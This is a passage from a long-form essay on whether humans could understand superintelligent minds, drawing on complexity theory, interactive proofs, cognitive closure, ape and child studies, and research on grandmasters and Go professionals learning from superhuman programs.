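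For a number hundreds of digits long, the cycle is much too long to list. Shor's method finds the cycle's length by making the routes to wrong answers cancel out while the routes to useful answers reinforce each other. The routes to 1 canceled in the same way for the single qubit. Anyone who grasps this understands something important about the computation, even without calculating any of its amplitudes.

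Nielsen compared this to how thermodynamics deals with gases. Nobody can follow the 10²² or so molecules in a liter of air, but it's easy to learn that squeezing the air into half the space at the same temperature doubles its pressure. He hoped for similar general principles about superintelligences, and answered "Certainly not" when Hanson asked whether it was useless to try to imagine a future with them.

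He still thought his example invalidated Sullivan's thesis that all sentient beings can comprehend the same things, but it weakens Sullivan's argument more than the thesis. If a Power used a large quantum computer, no one could carry out its thinking by hand in a universe like ours, so people couldn't come to understand it by simulating it. But Shor's algorithm shows that people can understand a computation they can't carry out. It is a favorable case, though, because Shor designed it around an idea that fits in a paragraph. A Power's computations might not have a simple idea behind them.

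Sullivan was moving toward a looser standard. In a reply to Leitl sent 18 minutes after Nielsen's first post, he wrote that people in 1798 couldn't have predicted 1898, and that he didn't expect to predict the future either. He thought people could imagine plenty of possibilities, and that whatever happened would very likely be explainable to them. This standard is much closer to Nielsen's thermodynamics than to working through a Power's program, but Sullivan still based it on the claim that people can act as universal Turing machines.

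### What "in principle" is worth

Sullivan always said that people could understand Powers in principle. Aaronson's 2011 essay argues that "in principle" may mean little once someone counts the time and memory required. He was especially interested in problems where these grow exponentially, such as filling in a truth table in which each new statement doubles the number of rows. The difference between a reasonable amount and an exponential one is like that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book, and Aaronson thought gaps of that size had to count as differences in kind.

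One of Aaronson's examples is a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in a table. The table lists every possible conversation up to some maximum length, along with what a particular person would say next. If every remark is one of a thousand sentences, there are 10³⁰ possible conversations of ten remarks. A realistic table would be far too big to fit in the universe, but it would be finite, so it is computable by Turing's standard. Aaronson concluded that anyone who thinks computers could never pass as human in conversation has to argue from the time or memory they would need, because the theory of what is computable can't rule it out.

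The same table also raises a problem for the universality claim. A human with a copy that listed a Power's replies could answer every question exactly as the Power would without understanding any of the answers. If the claim only meant that humans with unlimited paper could match a Power's answers, it would be true but would tell us nothing about understanding. Universalists need to show that people could grasp the Power's reasons, and with less work than writing out every case.

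Aaronson also suggests that knowing something can depend on how quickly one can compute it. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. A short program could find the next prime by testing one number after another, and mathematicians can prove that it would succeed, yet nobody would say that they know the next prime. For him, the difference is that there is a quick way to write out the digits of the first number, but no known quick method is guaranteed to find the next prime. He thinks a lot of ordinary knowledge also depends on speed. Knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge, for example, means being able to answer a huge range of questions in a reasonable time.

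If understanding works the same way, it depends partly on how quickly someone can answer questions. Someone who needs a billion years to answer each question about a Power's idea doesn't understand the idea, even if all her answers are right. Sullivan could reply that learning is slow only once, since a student may take a month to understand a theorem and then answer questions about it in seconds. That reply is fair when she can learn something that makes the later questions quick, but nobody has yet found such a shortcut for the next prime.

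Aaronson's kind of analysis is more favorable to Sullivan in another respect. Someone who runs an ordinary program by hand may be 10¹⁵ times slower than the original, but if she can always find the right page, that ratio stays about the same however long the program runs. Complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed for a computation grow with the size of the problem, ignores fixed factors like that, so by its standards she is as efficient as the Power. Aaronson admits that the theory's conclusions can become irrelevant when the fixed factors are extremely large, as this one is. *Complexity no Bar to AI* also points out that humans and machines can face the same theoretical limits and still perform very differently.

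Faster computers can make up for a large fixed factor in the amount of work, but they help much less when the work grows exponentially. The supercomputer Fugaku can more than offset a factor of 10¹⁵. When the work doubles with each extra qubit, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more qubits.

### Checking a Power's claims

A human who can't follow a Power's reasoning may still be able to check whether its conclusions are true. Aaronson describes a method in which Merlin, an all-powerful wizard whom nobody trusts, convinces King Arthur that two networks are different. Suppose each network has six dots, labeled A to F, and six lines. The lines form a hexagon in one network and two separate triangles in the other.

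Arthur secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles the labels and sends Merlin a list of the lines, such as AD, DF, FA, BC, CE, EB. Merlin sees that A, D and F make one triangle and B, C and E make another, so he says that Arthur started with the triangles. If the two networks had been the same apart from their labels, Merlin couldn't have worked out from the shuffled list which one Arthur had picked. He would have had to guess, with about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row.

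Anyone can tell a hexagon from two triangles, but the method also works for networks with ten thousand dots, which Arthur may have no idea how to compare. After twenty rounds he can be almost certain that the two networks differ. He still doesn't know why, because Merlin has only told him which network Arthur had picked in each round, which Arthur already knew.

More surprisingly, a checker can use questions to test a total that she could never add up herself. Take the expression 2xy + x + 3y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 3, 1 and 6, so they add up to 10. Suppose a Power falsely claims that they add up to 11. The checker can catch it like this:

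1. She asks for a formula that gives the total for each x, with y already added up. The true formula is 4x + 3. Its values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 7, which would give the lie away, so the Power offers 5x + 3, whose values add up to 11.
2. She picks a random value for x, which needn't be 0 or 1. Suppose it is 5. The Power's formula gives 28 and the true one gives 23. The two formulas agree only at x = 0, so almost any choice leaves the Power with another false total to defend.
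3. She keeps x at 5 and asks for a formula in y. The true one is 13y + 5, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 23. To get 28, the Power might offer 18y + 5.
4. She picks 4 for y. The Power's formula gives 77. She works out the original expression for x = 5 and y = 4 herself, gets 57, and knows that the Power lied.

Since there were only four values, she would have done better to add them up directly. But an expression with a hundred such variables has more than 10³⁰ values, and this method still takes only a hundred rounds.

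In 1990 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir used a more elaborate version to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP, short for interactive proof, covers the claims that a checker with limited time can verify by questioning a much stronger prover. PSPACE covers the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Both include the question of who can force a win in games such as Hex, and in chess if the number of moves is suitably limited. So if a Power announced that White could force a win from some position, a human helped by an ordinary computer could in principle check the claim by asking questions instead of reading the full proof.

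This lets humans rely on a Power that they can't follow, but only for claims precise enough to turn into mathematics. It also depends on the checker's privacy. If Merlin can see into Arthur's study, he can pass the test even when the two networks are the same, and a Power might be very good at finding out what its questioner was going to ask. Even when the method works, the checker doesn't learn why a claim is true, so humans might end up with a long list of a Power's discoveries that they had every reason to believe but couldn't explain.

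### Limits that bind Powers too

Powers would have limits of their own if their thinking is computation. Suppose a Power had a program that could always tell whether any other program would eventually stop. It could then write a second program that uses the first to get a prediction about itself, then runs forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops if the prediction is that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so the first program can't exist. Turing proved this in 1936, and the problem of telling whether a program will stop is known as the halting problem. Aaronson notes that a scaled-down version of the proof shows that some problems can't be solved much faster than they already are, so even a Power would need that time to solve them.

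Some truths also have no explanation, because no description of them is shorter than the truths themselves. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov measured the complexity of a row of digits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million 1s. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ rows of a hundred 1s and 0s, and fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter than such a row. So fewer than one row in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. The others are like the quintillion random digits, which a Power could memorize but not understand any better than a human could.

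The length of the shortest program varies with the programming language, but only by a limited amount. We can run a Power's programs in a human language by putting a translator in front of them, and the same translator works for every program. So a Power's private concepts could make its descriptions shorter than ours by at most the translator's length. This is encouraging for universalists, since it means a Power's language can't express anything that ours can't. But the translator might fill ten billion books, and a short program isn't always easy to understand.

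Humans and Powers can share limits without being equals, just as snails and rockets are both slower than light. Computer scientists doubt that any method can quickly find the shortest round trip through every possible list of cities. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that programs have found the best route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. No human could do anything like this by hand, and the theory leaves room for a Power to do much better still.

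### Falling behind

Suppose the universalists are right, and every idea a Power has can be explained to a patient human. She could still fall far behind. If the Power has ten thousand new ideas a day and she needs a day to understand each one, then after a year she has understood 365 out of 3.65 million. She could have chosen any of them, so none was beyond her. But if new ideas depend on old ones, as they do in mathematics, she may have to work through years of earlier ideas before she can start on today's.

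A historian could be content with understanding that comes too late to use, as Sullivan was with the expired keys that his 8086 found. But someone who has to decide this week whether to let a Power go ahead with its plan needs to understand it now, even if she is sure that her great-grandchildren will be able to explain the plan.

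## What comparisons with animals and other people show

Sullivan thought Powers would surpass people only in speed and memory. Those who think he was wrong have often pointed to animals such as dogs and goldfish, which lack something other than speed and memory.

Vinge used comparisons with animals for years. He brought up chimpanzees and goldfish in the list discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), after another member suggested that the Singularity was only a horizon that would keep receding as people improved themselves. Vinge answered that the human mind had been flexible enough for past horizons, but that this change would very likely be greater in kind. He added that people who had augmented their own minds might adapt to it easily. In a 2008 interview, published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he returned to the goldfish, saying that it could not understand what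 he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

Vinge's 1993 essay also compares how fast humans and animals in general adapt. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. This is a reason to expect rapid progress from Powers, but not to think that people couldn't understand the results. Vinge's support for that claim comes from the goldfish comparison.

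In a careful version of the argument, brain structure prevents members of every other species from ever grasping some things that humans grasp. Evolution also produced human brains, from the same kinds of cells, and it favored whatever helped people survive and have children. It would be strange if only human brains had no such limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* quotes Charles Darwin, who called the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "one of degree and not of kind".

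Even if the argument works, it shows only that some truths are beyond humans. Those truths might also be beyond Powers, as a general solution to the halting problem is. A defender can reply that a brain with a different design would probably have different limits, which seems fair.

The animals' failures are harder to weigh as evidence of human limits. If dogs, goldfish and chimpanzees are each limited by something different, humans probably have a limit too. But if they all fail because they lack one ability that humans have, their failures amount to a single observation, which doesn't show whether a species with that ability is also limited.

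### Problems and mysteries

In the 1970s the American linguist Noam Chomsky divided unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. He illustrated mysteries with a rat in a maze where the correct turn is right at every prime-numbered junction and left at all the others. Rats are good at mazes, but they could never master this one because they can't acquire the concept of a prime number.

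The route begins left, right, right, left, right, left, right, left, left, left, right. Many people would have trouble with it too if nobody told them the rule. Someone who had never learned to count would have little hope of working it out, but you could teach her. Humans could therefore fail to answer a question for centuries and still, unlike the rat, be able to learn the answer.

Chomsky's reason for expecting mysteries is more persuasive than the rat example. He argued that children learn a language quickly from patchy evidence because they are born ready for languages of a certain kind. The same readiness would make a very different kind of language hard or impossible to learn. A mind with no built-in leanings would escape such limits, but it wouldn't learn anything. This is plausible for what children absorb without effort, but adults have other ways of learning. Many people learn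 a programming language from a book, for example, though no two-year-old picks one up by overhearing it.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor introduced the term epistemic boundedness in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) for the view that the mind's structure limits which problems people can solve, and so what they can know. He thought nearly any serious theory of the mind implied such a limit.

The British philosopher Colin McGinn defined the idea precisely in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. He gave the example of a mind that can form ideas only of things it can perceive. It could think about rivers and stones but never about atoms, even though atoms would be as real in its world as in ours.

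McGinn believed that humans cannot grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Looking inward shows people their experiences but not their brain cells, while examining a brain shows only cells and electrical signals. He also argued that nobody could infer the missing property from facts about the brain, because explaining physical facts only ever requires more physical facts. He concluded that consciousness has a natural explanation that humans will never have. His claim about inference is the weakest step. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain electricity and magnetism by mechanical pushes and pulls, but eventually had to accept fields as something new.

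Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, found comparisons with monkeys unconvincing. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he pointed out that a monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, and isn't even puzzled by them. Humans are puzzled by how brains produce consciousness, so they must understand the question, which puts them in a very different position from the monkey. Dennett added that people can in principle understand every grammatical sentence of their language, and asked why they then couldn't understand whatever set of sentences gives the solution.

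His first point works well against McGinn, who named a question that people can ask. It works less well against Yudkowsky, because Powers might also have questions that no human could ask. People wouldn't be puzzled by those questions, just as the monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, so a lack of puzzlement doesn't show that there are none. His point about sentences too readily treats understanding each sentence as understanding them all together, and the thirty-line proof about multiples of 30 showed that these are different.

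The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry made a more useful distinction in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). A mind may be unable to represent the correct theory of something, or it may be able to represent the theory but have no intuitive grasp of it, so that the theory never feels like an explanation. They argued that McGinn had shown at most that humans have the second limit when it comes to consciousness.

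Four-dimensional shapes are a simple example of something humans can reason about but can't picture. The diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, and the longest line through a cube of that size is √3. A teenager can work out that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners and that the longest line through it is √4, or exactly 2. A Power with the right kind of brain might see the shape directly, as Yudkowsky's AI with a codic cortex sees errors in code. So Powers would quite likely grasp some things intuitively that humans never could. But humans might still be able to represent those things, write down correct theories about them and give reasons for what the theories imply.

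### One missing ability or many

Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, answered the comparison with dogs by saying that dogs aren't very good at understanding each other either, in the sense people mean by the word. If a dog can't understand even another dog, its failure to understand people has little to do with how complicated people are. He also complained that the comparison treats predicting and understanding as the same thing.

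The comparison runs into the same difficulty when extended downward. If Powers are to humans as humans are to dogs, then something ought to be to dogs as dogs are to humans. A trout might qualify, but it doesn't seem to understand its own affairs while finding those of dogs beyond it. Humans and other animals are the only clear case of one kind of mind understanding what another can't, and a single case is a weak basis for extrapolation.

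Still, Sullivan made it sound too simple, because animals differ in how much they can work out. John Pilley and Alliston Reid reported in 2011 that a border collie called Chaser had learned the names of 1,022 toys and could fetch them on request. Chimpanzees use tools in ways that dogs don't. There may well be several steps between a trout and a chimpanzee. Sullivan's argument depends on one later step, taken only by humans, having made everything else understandable. He describes a step of this kind in his comparison with BlooP and FlooP.

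Robin Hanson, who blamed the goldfish's failure on its lack of abstract thought, gave another reason for doubt in *Incomprehensible Minds*, a July list post (Hanson, 1998). He said that if Powers were to people as people are to ants, the sciences of mind must have failed terribly. Researchers already have concepts for sorting humans, animals and computers, and people can use those concepts to imagine many other possible minds. Anyone who believes in an incomprehensible Power has to think that researchers lack the important concepts, and that such a Power will arrive before the world has built many of the minds people can imagine.

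Hanson didn't claim that anyone could foresee the details, and he expected predictions to fail eventually because too many outcomes were possible. But his objection proves less than he wanted, because sciences often turn out to lack important concepts, as chemistry did before electrons were discovered. It wouldn't be surprising if the sciences of mind were in the same position today. Chemists did eventually learn about electrons, though, which supports Hanson's view that people can learn the concepts they are missing.

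Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, perhaps slowly. He still had an intuition against it, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He described a creature with extraordinarily good hunches. A vast society of simpler processes would sort and compare information below its awareness, and the part at the top that made the decisions might not be much deeper than a human. People could perhaps talk to such a creature quite easily, but both they and the creature might be unable to find out why its hunches were right.

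In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that the step from chimpanzees to modern humans can't happen again. Humans went from no symbolic language to a language in which they can state theories, and from no accumulated technology to machines developed from earlier ones. He calls these zero-to-one differences. Physicists can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a better theory could improve the predictions only slightly. Biologists could discover evolution by natural selection only once.

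Whether a step counts as going from zero to one depends on how it is described. People had physics in 1850 but no quantum theory, and they had no theory of computation until the 1930s. Like every new subject, both started from zero. Vinding is probably right that having concepts at all is a special step, because a mind without them can't take any of the later ones. But to conclude that no step of that size remains, he has to assume that a mind with some concepts can acquire all the others. That assumption is close to Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers, and it needs a separate argument.

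People who expect a higher level of comprehension have a good reply to all these critics. If there is a top level, humans reached it with brains that were good enough for planting crops, and it is unclear why starting a civilization should take the same intelligence as understanding everything. It seems simpler to suppose that comprehension keeps rising, and that our ancestors stopped at the first level that let them build villages. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilization, and that they filled the role because they got there first.

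The match is less of a coincidence if the ability that led to farming is also the one that lets people understand anything. A company that buys a computer for payroll also gets a machine that can play chess, because the practical way to handle payroll is with a programmable machine. Similarly, a species that can put ideas into words and build on them will probably take up farming at some point, and perhaps it can also understand anything. The dates also don't fit the simplest version of the critics' argument. Humans much like us lived for some 200,000 years before anyone farmed, and then people in several parts of the world started independently within a few thousand years. But the critics can still ask why the ability to use language would also be enough to understand anything. That is a fair reason to doubt the universality claim, though nobody can say how strong it is without knowing what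 else language brings with it.

### Apes and small children

Experiments can test some of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), theorists in many disciplines came to suspect that humans have special adaptations for social thinking. The rival idea is that humans are more intelligent in every way. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had had no schooling.

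The researchers gave all of them the same tests, which took several hours over a number of days. Ten tasks dealt with the physical world and included tracking a reward as it moved between hiding places, choosing the larger of two amounts, and using a stick to reach something. The other six were social. In one, a person showed how to get a reward out of a plastic tube, and the researchers watched whether the ape or child did it the same way.

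| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children were level with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, and the chimpanzees were better at using the stick. The children did much better at learning from others, communicating, and working out what others wanted. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led on both kinds of task.

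The primatologist Frans de Waal and three colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair because a human tested both the children and the apes. The tester's species would matter most on the social tasks and could have exaggerated the gap, but it doesn't explain why the children had no lead on the physical tasks.

In 2014, Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues reported that two-year-old children and apes were similarly good at reasoning about the physical world. By the age of four, the children were ahead on these skills as well, while the apes had hardly improved. This is what you would expect if children use their social skills to learn other skills.

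So the human lead looks largely cultural. Vinding similarly argues that the great leap came between early humans and today's, long after our ancestors had separated from those of chimpanzees. An adult from 50,000 years ago would have found a physics lecture as baffling as a chimpanzee does, but her baby, raised today, could probably have learned to give one. If individual human brains aren't so far above apes' brains, it is less obvious that a Power's somewhat better brain would put its thoughts beyond our reach.

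But a species needs a suitable brain to make use of culture. The American psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home from 1947, and after several years of training she could say about four words. Chimpanzees' throats are badly suited to speech, but even those that learned more than a hundred hand signs never used them to discuss science. The apes in Herrmann's experiment also saw the demonstration with the tube, and most of them couldn't make use of it. A fairly specific difference in brains was enough to give humans access to thousands of years of accumulated ideas while chimpanzees got almost none. Someone who expects a Power to understand things humans never could can reasonably ask whether its mind might differ from ours in a similar way.

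### Comparing people with people

People also differ in what they can understand, and some of these differences come from culture. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 the psychologist Michael Frank and colleagues laid out up to ten spools of thread and asked Pirahã adults to put down the same number of balloons. The adults did this accurately when they could see the spools, but they made more mistakes when the researchers hid the spools first. They understood what it means for two sets to match, but they lacked number words, which other people learn in childhood and use to remember the size of a set.

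The American interpreter Susan Schaller described a more extreme case in *A Man Without Words* (1991). She taught sign language to a 27-year-old deaf man who had grown up without any language. For days he copied her signs without realizing that they stood for anything. Then he understood that the sign for a cat was its name, and he began asking for the names of everything in the room. This is one teacher's memoir, not an experiment. But it describes something very like Vinding's zero-to-one step in an adult whose brain was already capable of it.

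Other differences don't go away with teaching. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities never learn to count, even with years of patient help. This is stronger evidence than the student who can't learn linear algebra, because the teaching has gone on much longer. It shows that brains limit what some people can learn, and that the threshold Egan had in mind would have some humans below it and others above. Sullivan had allowed for this by restricting his thesis to undamaged human beings. But the fact that some people fall below one threshold doesn't tell us whether there is a higher one that no human can reach.

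If people above Egan's threshold differ only in speed, better teaching should close many of the gaps between them. The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported in 1984 that the average student with a private tutor did better than about 98 percent of students in an ordinary class. Later studies found smaller benefits from tutoring, and nobody has continued the teaching for the decades it might take to tell whether a student is learning slowly or is unable to learn.

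Vinding uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, an early beginner has about 300 points. Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3,600. By those estimates, the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Computers needed more than forty years and a roughly million-fold increase in computing power to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

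The chess example is a useful warning against assuming that all humans are bunched together at the bottom of an enormous scale. But Elo ratings measure who wins, and even a perfect player can only draw against an opponent who makes no serious mistakes, which compresses the top of the scale. Much of the gap between the beginner and Carlsen also comes from practice, so the example is better evidence that people can learn a great deal than of how far above them a Power could be.

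### What insects get right

Hal Finney mentioned butterflies and lice in 1998 as part of a longer argument about the limits of such comparisons. People often said that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, and concluded that humans could understand nothing about posthumans. Finney objected that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand humans isn't comparable to a human failure to understand posthumans. To make the comparison fair, he replaced understanding with the rough model of the world that insects have in their instincts.

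He then asked whether this model works for humans at the same level of detail as for everything else, and it mostly does. The butterfly treats a person as a possible threat, which is sensible because some people do try to catch butterflies. The butterfly can't predict an election, but it doesn't try to predict anything of that kind about other animals either.

The argument is a good answer to Vinge's opaque wall because it grants an enormous gap between humans and posthumans and still leaves room for prediction. It is less reassuring about safety. Insects' instincts serve them well around humans partly because the species whose instincts failed have died out, and evolution had a long time to adjust the others. Old instincts can fail badly when people do something new. For example, a hedgehog's habit of rolling into a ball protects it well from foxes but not from cars.

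Humans should be able to do better than hedgehogs, because humans have general theories. Vinding quotes the American technologist Ramez Naam on a Matrioshka brain, an imagined computer that surrounds a star and uses all its energy. Naam says he could calculate the limits on its computing power, and that the speed of light would delay any communication with others like it. The nearest star system to the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so a brain here would wait more than eight years for a reply from one there. Chimpanzees have no comparable knowledge of the limits on what people can do.

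However, knowing how long a message takes doesn't reveal what is in it. Naam's calculations would be equally correct if the two brains were exchanging proofs or jokes. They are evidence that humans would understand the circumstances of a Power's life, but, like Finney's argument, they don't address its thoughts.

### Higher or only stranger

Both Vinge's goldfish comparison and the sequence from dogs to humans to Powers depend on the assumption that minds can be ranked by intelligence. On one popular version of this scale, which Vinding criticizes, rats are at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the average human at 98 and Einstein at 100, with future AI many hundreds of points higher.

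In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there is no correct way to weigh the many possible goals and environments against each other. Humans learn languages easily, but they can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Two formulas for scoring intelligence could be about equally reasonable and still give the same mind very different scores.

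A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose three minds have these scores on three abilities:

| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Mind B | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Mind C | 10 | 1 | 3 |

If all three abilities count equally, C beats B by 14 points to 13. If the second ability counts double, B wins by 19 to 15. The order changes only because the weights do, so it makes little sense to ask which mind is really more intelligent. But A beats B however you weigh the abilities, because it is better at all of them. A Power that surpassed humans at everything would likewise rank above them under any weighting, so the comparison wouldn't need a single scale of intelligence.

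Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a mind is likely. They expect humans to remain better at some things as long as AI systems are built so differently from brains. But the incomprehensibility claim requires only one idea that no human could grasp, and the Power could have such an idea even if it were worse than people at some tasks, such as tying shoelaces. Giving up the scale means we can no longer picture a next step above humans like the step from goldfish to humans, but it doesn't refute the incomprehensibility claim.

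Humans might also be unable to understand some of what a mind knows because that mind is strange. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and AI strange, meaning that AI's abilities or methods differ from those of typical human intelligence. They suggest that the stranger a mind is, the more easily people miss what it is up to. Octopuses, for example, are stranger to us than dogs, and we have trouble understanding even their goals, although nobody thinks they are far more intelligent than we are. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on language models, similarly raises the possibility that another intelligence might organize its knowledge using different distinctions from ours.

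Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, offer a modest example. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it a completely different label. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a new classifier on pictures altered this way, using the labels that looked wrong to people. It then did far better than chance on ordinary photographs, so the altered pictures must have contained patterns that were useful for telling objects apart. This was evidence against critics who had taken the mistakes as proof that such programs had learned nothing real. Even after showing that the patterns existed, the researchers couldn't see them.

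## What people have learned from machines that outperform them

People have worked hard to learn what programs have found in chess, Go and mathematics. Programs play chess and Go far better than any human, and in 2026 they began to solve mathematical problems that experts had worked on for decades without success. None of these systems is a Power, but they give some idea of what happens when people try to catch up with a machine in one field.

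### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and learned everything else by playing against itself. It never saw a human game. Researchers could nevertheless find many familiar human chess concepts in the numbers inside its neural network, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the opposite: ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't. They wanted to know whether the best players in the world could learn them. (A preprint of the study appeared in 2023.)

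When AlphaZero considers a position, its network turns the board into thousands of numbers, and a search explores possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with one it rated lower. They looked for a weighted sum of the numbers that was higher at every step of the better continuation, and they favored sums that gave most of the numbers no weight. Suppose there were only three numbers, and they were 4, 7 and 2 in the better continuation and 4, 3 and 5 in the worse one. Only the second number is higher in the better continuation, so it would get all the weight. One of the layers the researchers studied had 16,384 numbers, and they compared many steps at once. Each set of weights they found was a candidate concept, with no name or description, only positions in which it seemed to guide AlphaZero's choice.

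Most of the candidate concepts were no use for teaching. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which eliminated 27.1 percent of the rest. At those rates, fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates would remain.

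Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, without explanation. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

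Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop farther along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later it gave up its queen, which beginners learn is worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, which together are worth six. This usually bad trade worked because the pawn move had exposed Black's king. Without that pawn move, White would have had a losing position. A person can follow this once somebody points it out, although a world-class player had missed it.

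The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some concepts. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for stranger moves than usual, which would raise their scores without teaching them any particular concept. A comparison group that studied equally strange but unrelated moves could have helped rule this out.

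It is also hard to say what the successful grandmasters understood. The researchers tried to describe one of the concepts in words, but warned that their description might be incomplete and that it was not immediately clear what the concept's puzzles had in common. A player who finds the right move in a new position has learned more than a list of answers, but may still be unable to say why the move is right, as chess masters sometimes are when they see a sacrifice at a glance.

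The teachability filter matters most for the dispute between Yudkowsky and Sullivan. Yudkowsky had in mind ideas that were real and useful but impossible to teach, and the researchers would have discarded any such idea before a human saw it. The discarded 97.6 percent wasn't necessarily full of these ideas, since much of it may have been noise, common knowledge, or patterns that fitted only one position. The method would also have missed any idea that no single weighted sum could represent. And the filter tested whether another version of AlphaZero could learn a concept, which didn't guarantee that a human could. The experiment therefore supports the view that people can learn some of what a superhuman program knows, but it doesn't show how much.

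Chess endgames suggest that people can learn some of what machines discover but may not be able to understand all of it. With only a few pieces on the board, a computer can work backward from every possible checkmate and list the best move in every position. In 1983 the American computer scientist Ken Thompson used this method to show that two bishops can usually beat a knight, although textbooks had taught for more than a century that the knight could hold out. The grandmaster John Nunn spent years studying tables of this kind and turned some of them into advice that people can use. Other tables have been harder to learn from. After playing through a win that takes more than 240 moves, the Dutch writer Tim Krabbé thought that a grandmaster would understand it no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. He compared it to hearing the meaning of life in Estonian. People can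 learn Estonian, but nobody knows whether those moves have any explanation beyond the table itself.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go, in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, offers a much larger sample. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Other superhuman programs followed within about a year, and professionals could then study with them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first sixty moves of their games.

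Researchers used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to grade human players' moves. If KataGo's choice would have given the player a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's move gave 52 percent, the move lost three points and scored 97 out of 100. The grades changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the records had played before. Before superhuman programs appeared, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves by the same players. Afterward, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, so the gap shrank to 0.09. These changes are small for a single move, but they can add up over the thirty moves each player makes in the first sixty. Players also started leaving known sequences earlier in the game.

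Players could have done all this by memorizing the programs' favorite openings, so the researchers looked for improvement where memory would be little help. About 60 percent of the moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although almost every game had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations. The rise in novelty remained when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the older records, so that copied moves would no longer count as new.

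This is good evidence that professionals learned something general, but weaker evidence about why, because the study compares periods and can't rule out every other change after 2016 as the cause. A player can also improve by acquiring better instincts without knowing the reasons for them. Of the five meanings of "understand", the Go records come closest to measuring prediction, because they show that players became better at telling which moves would turn out well.

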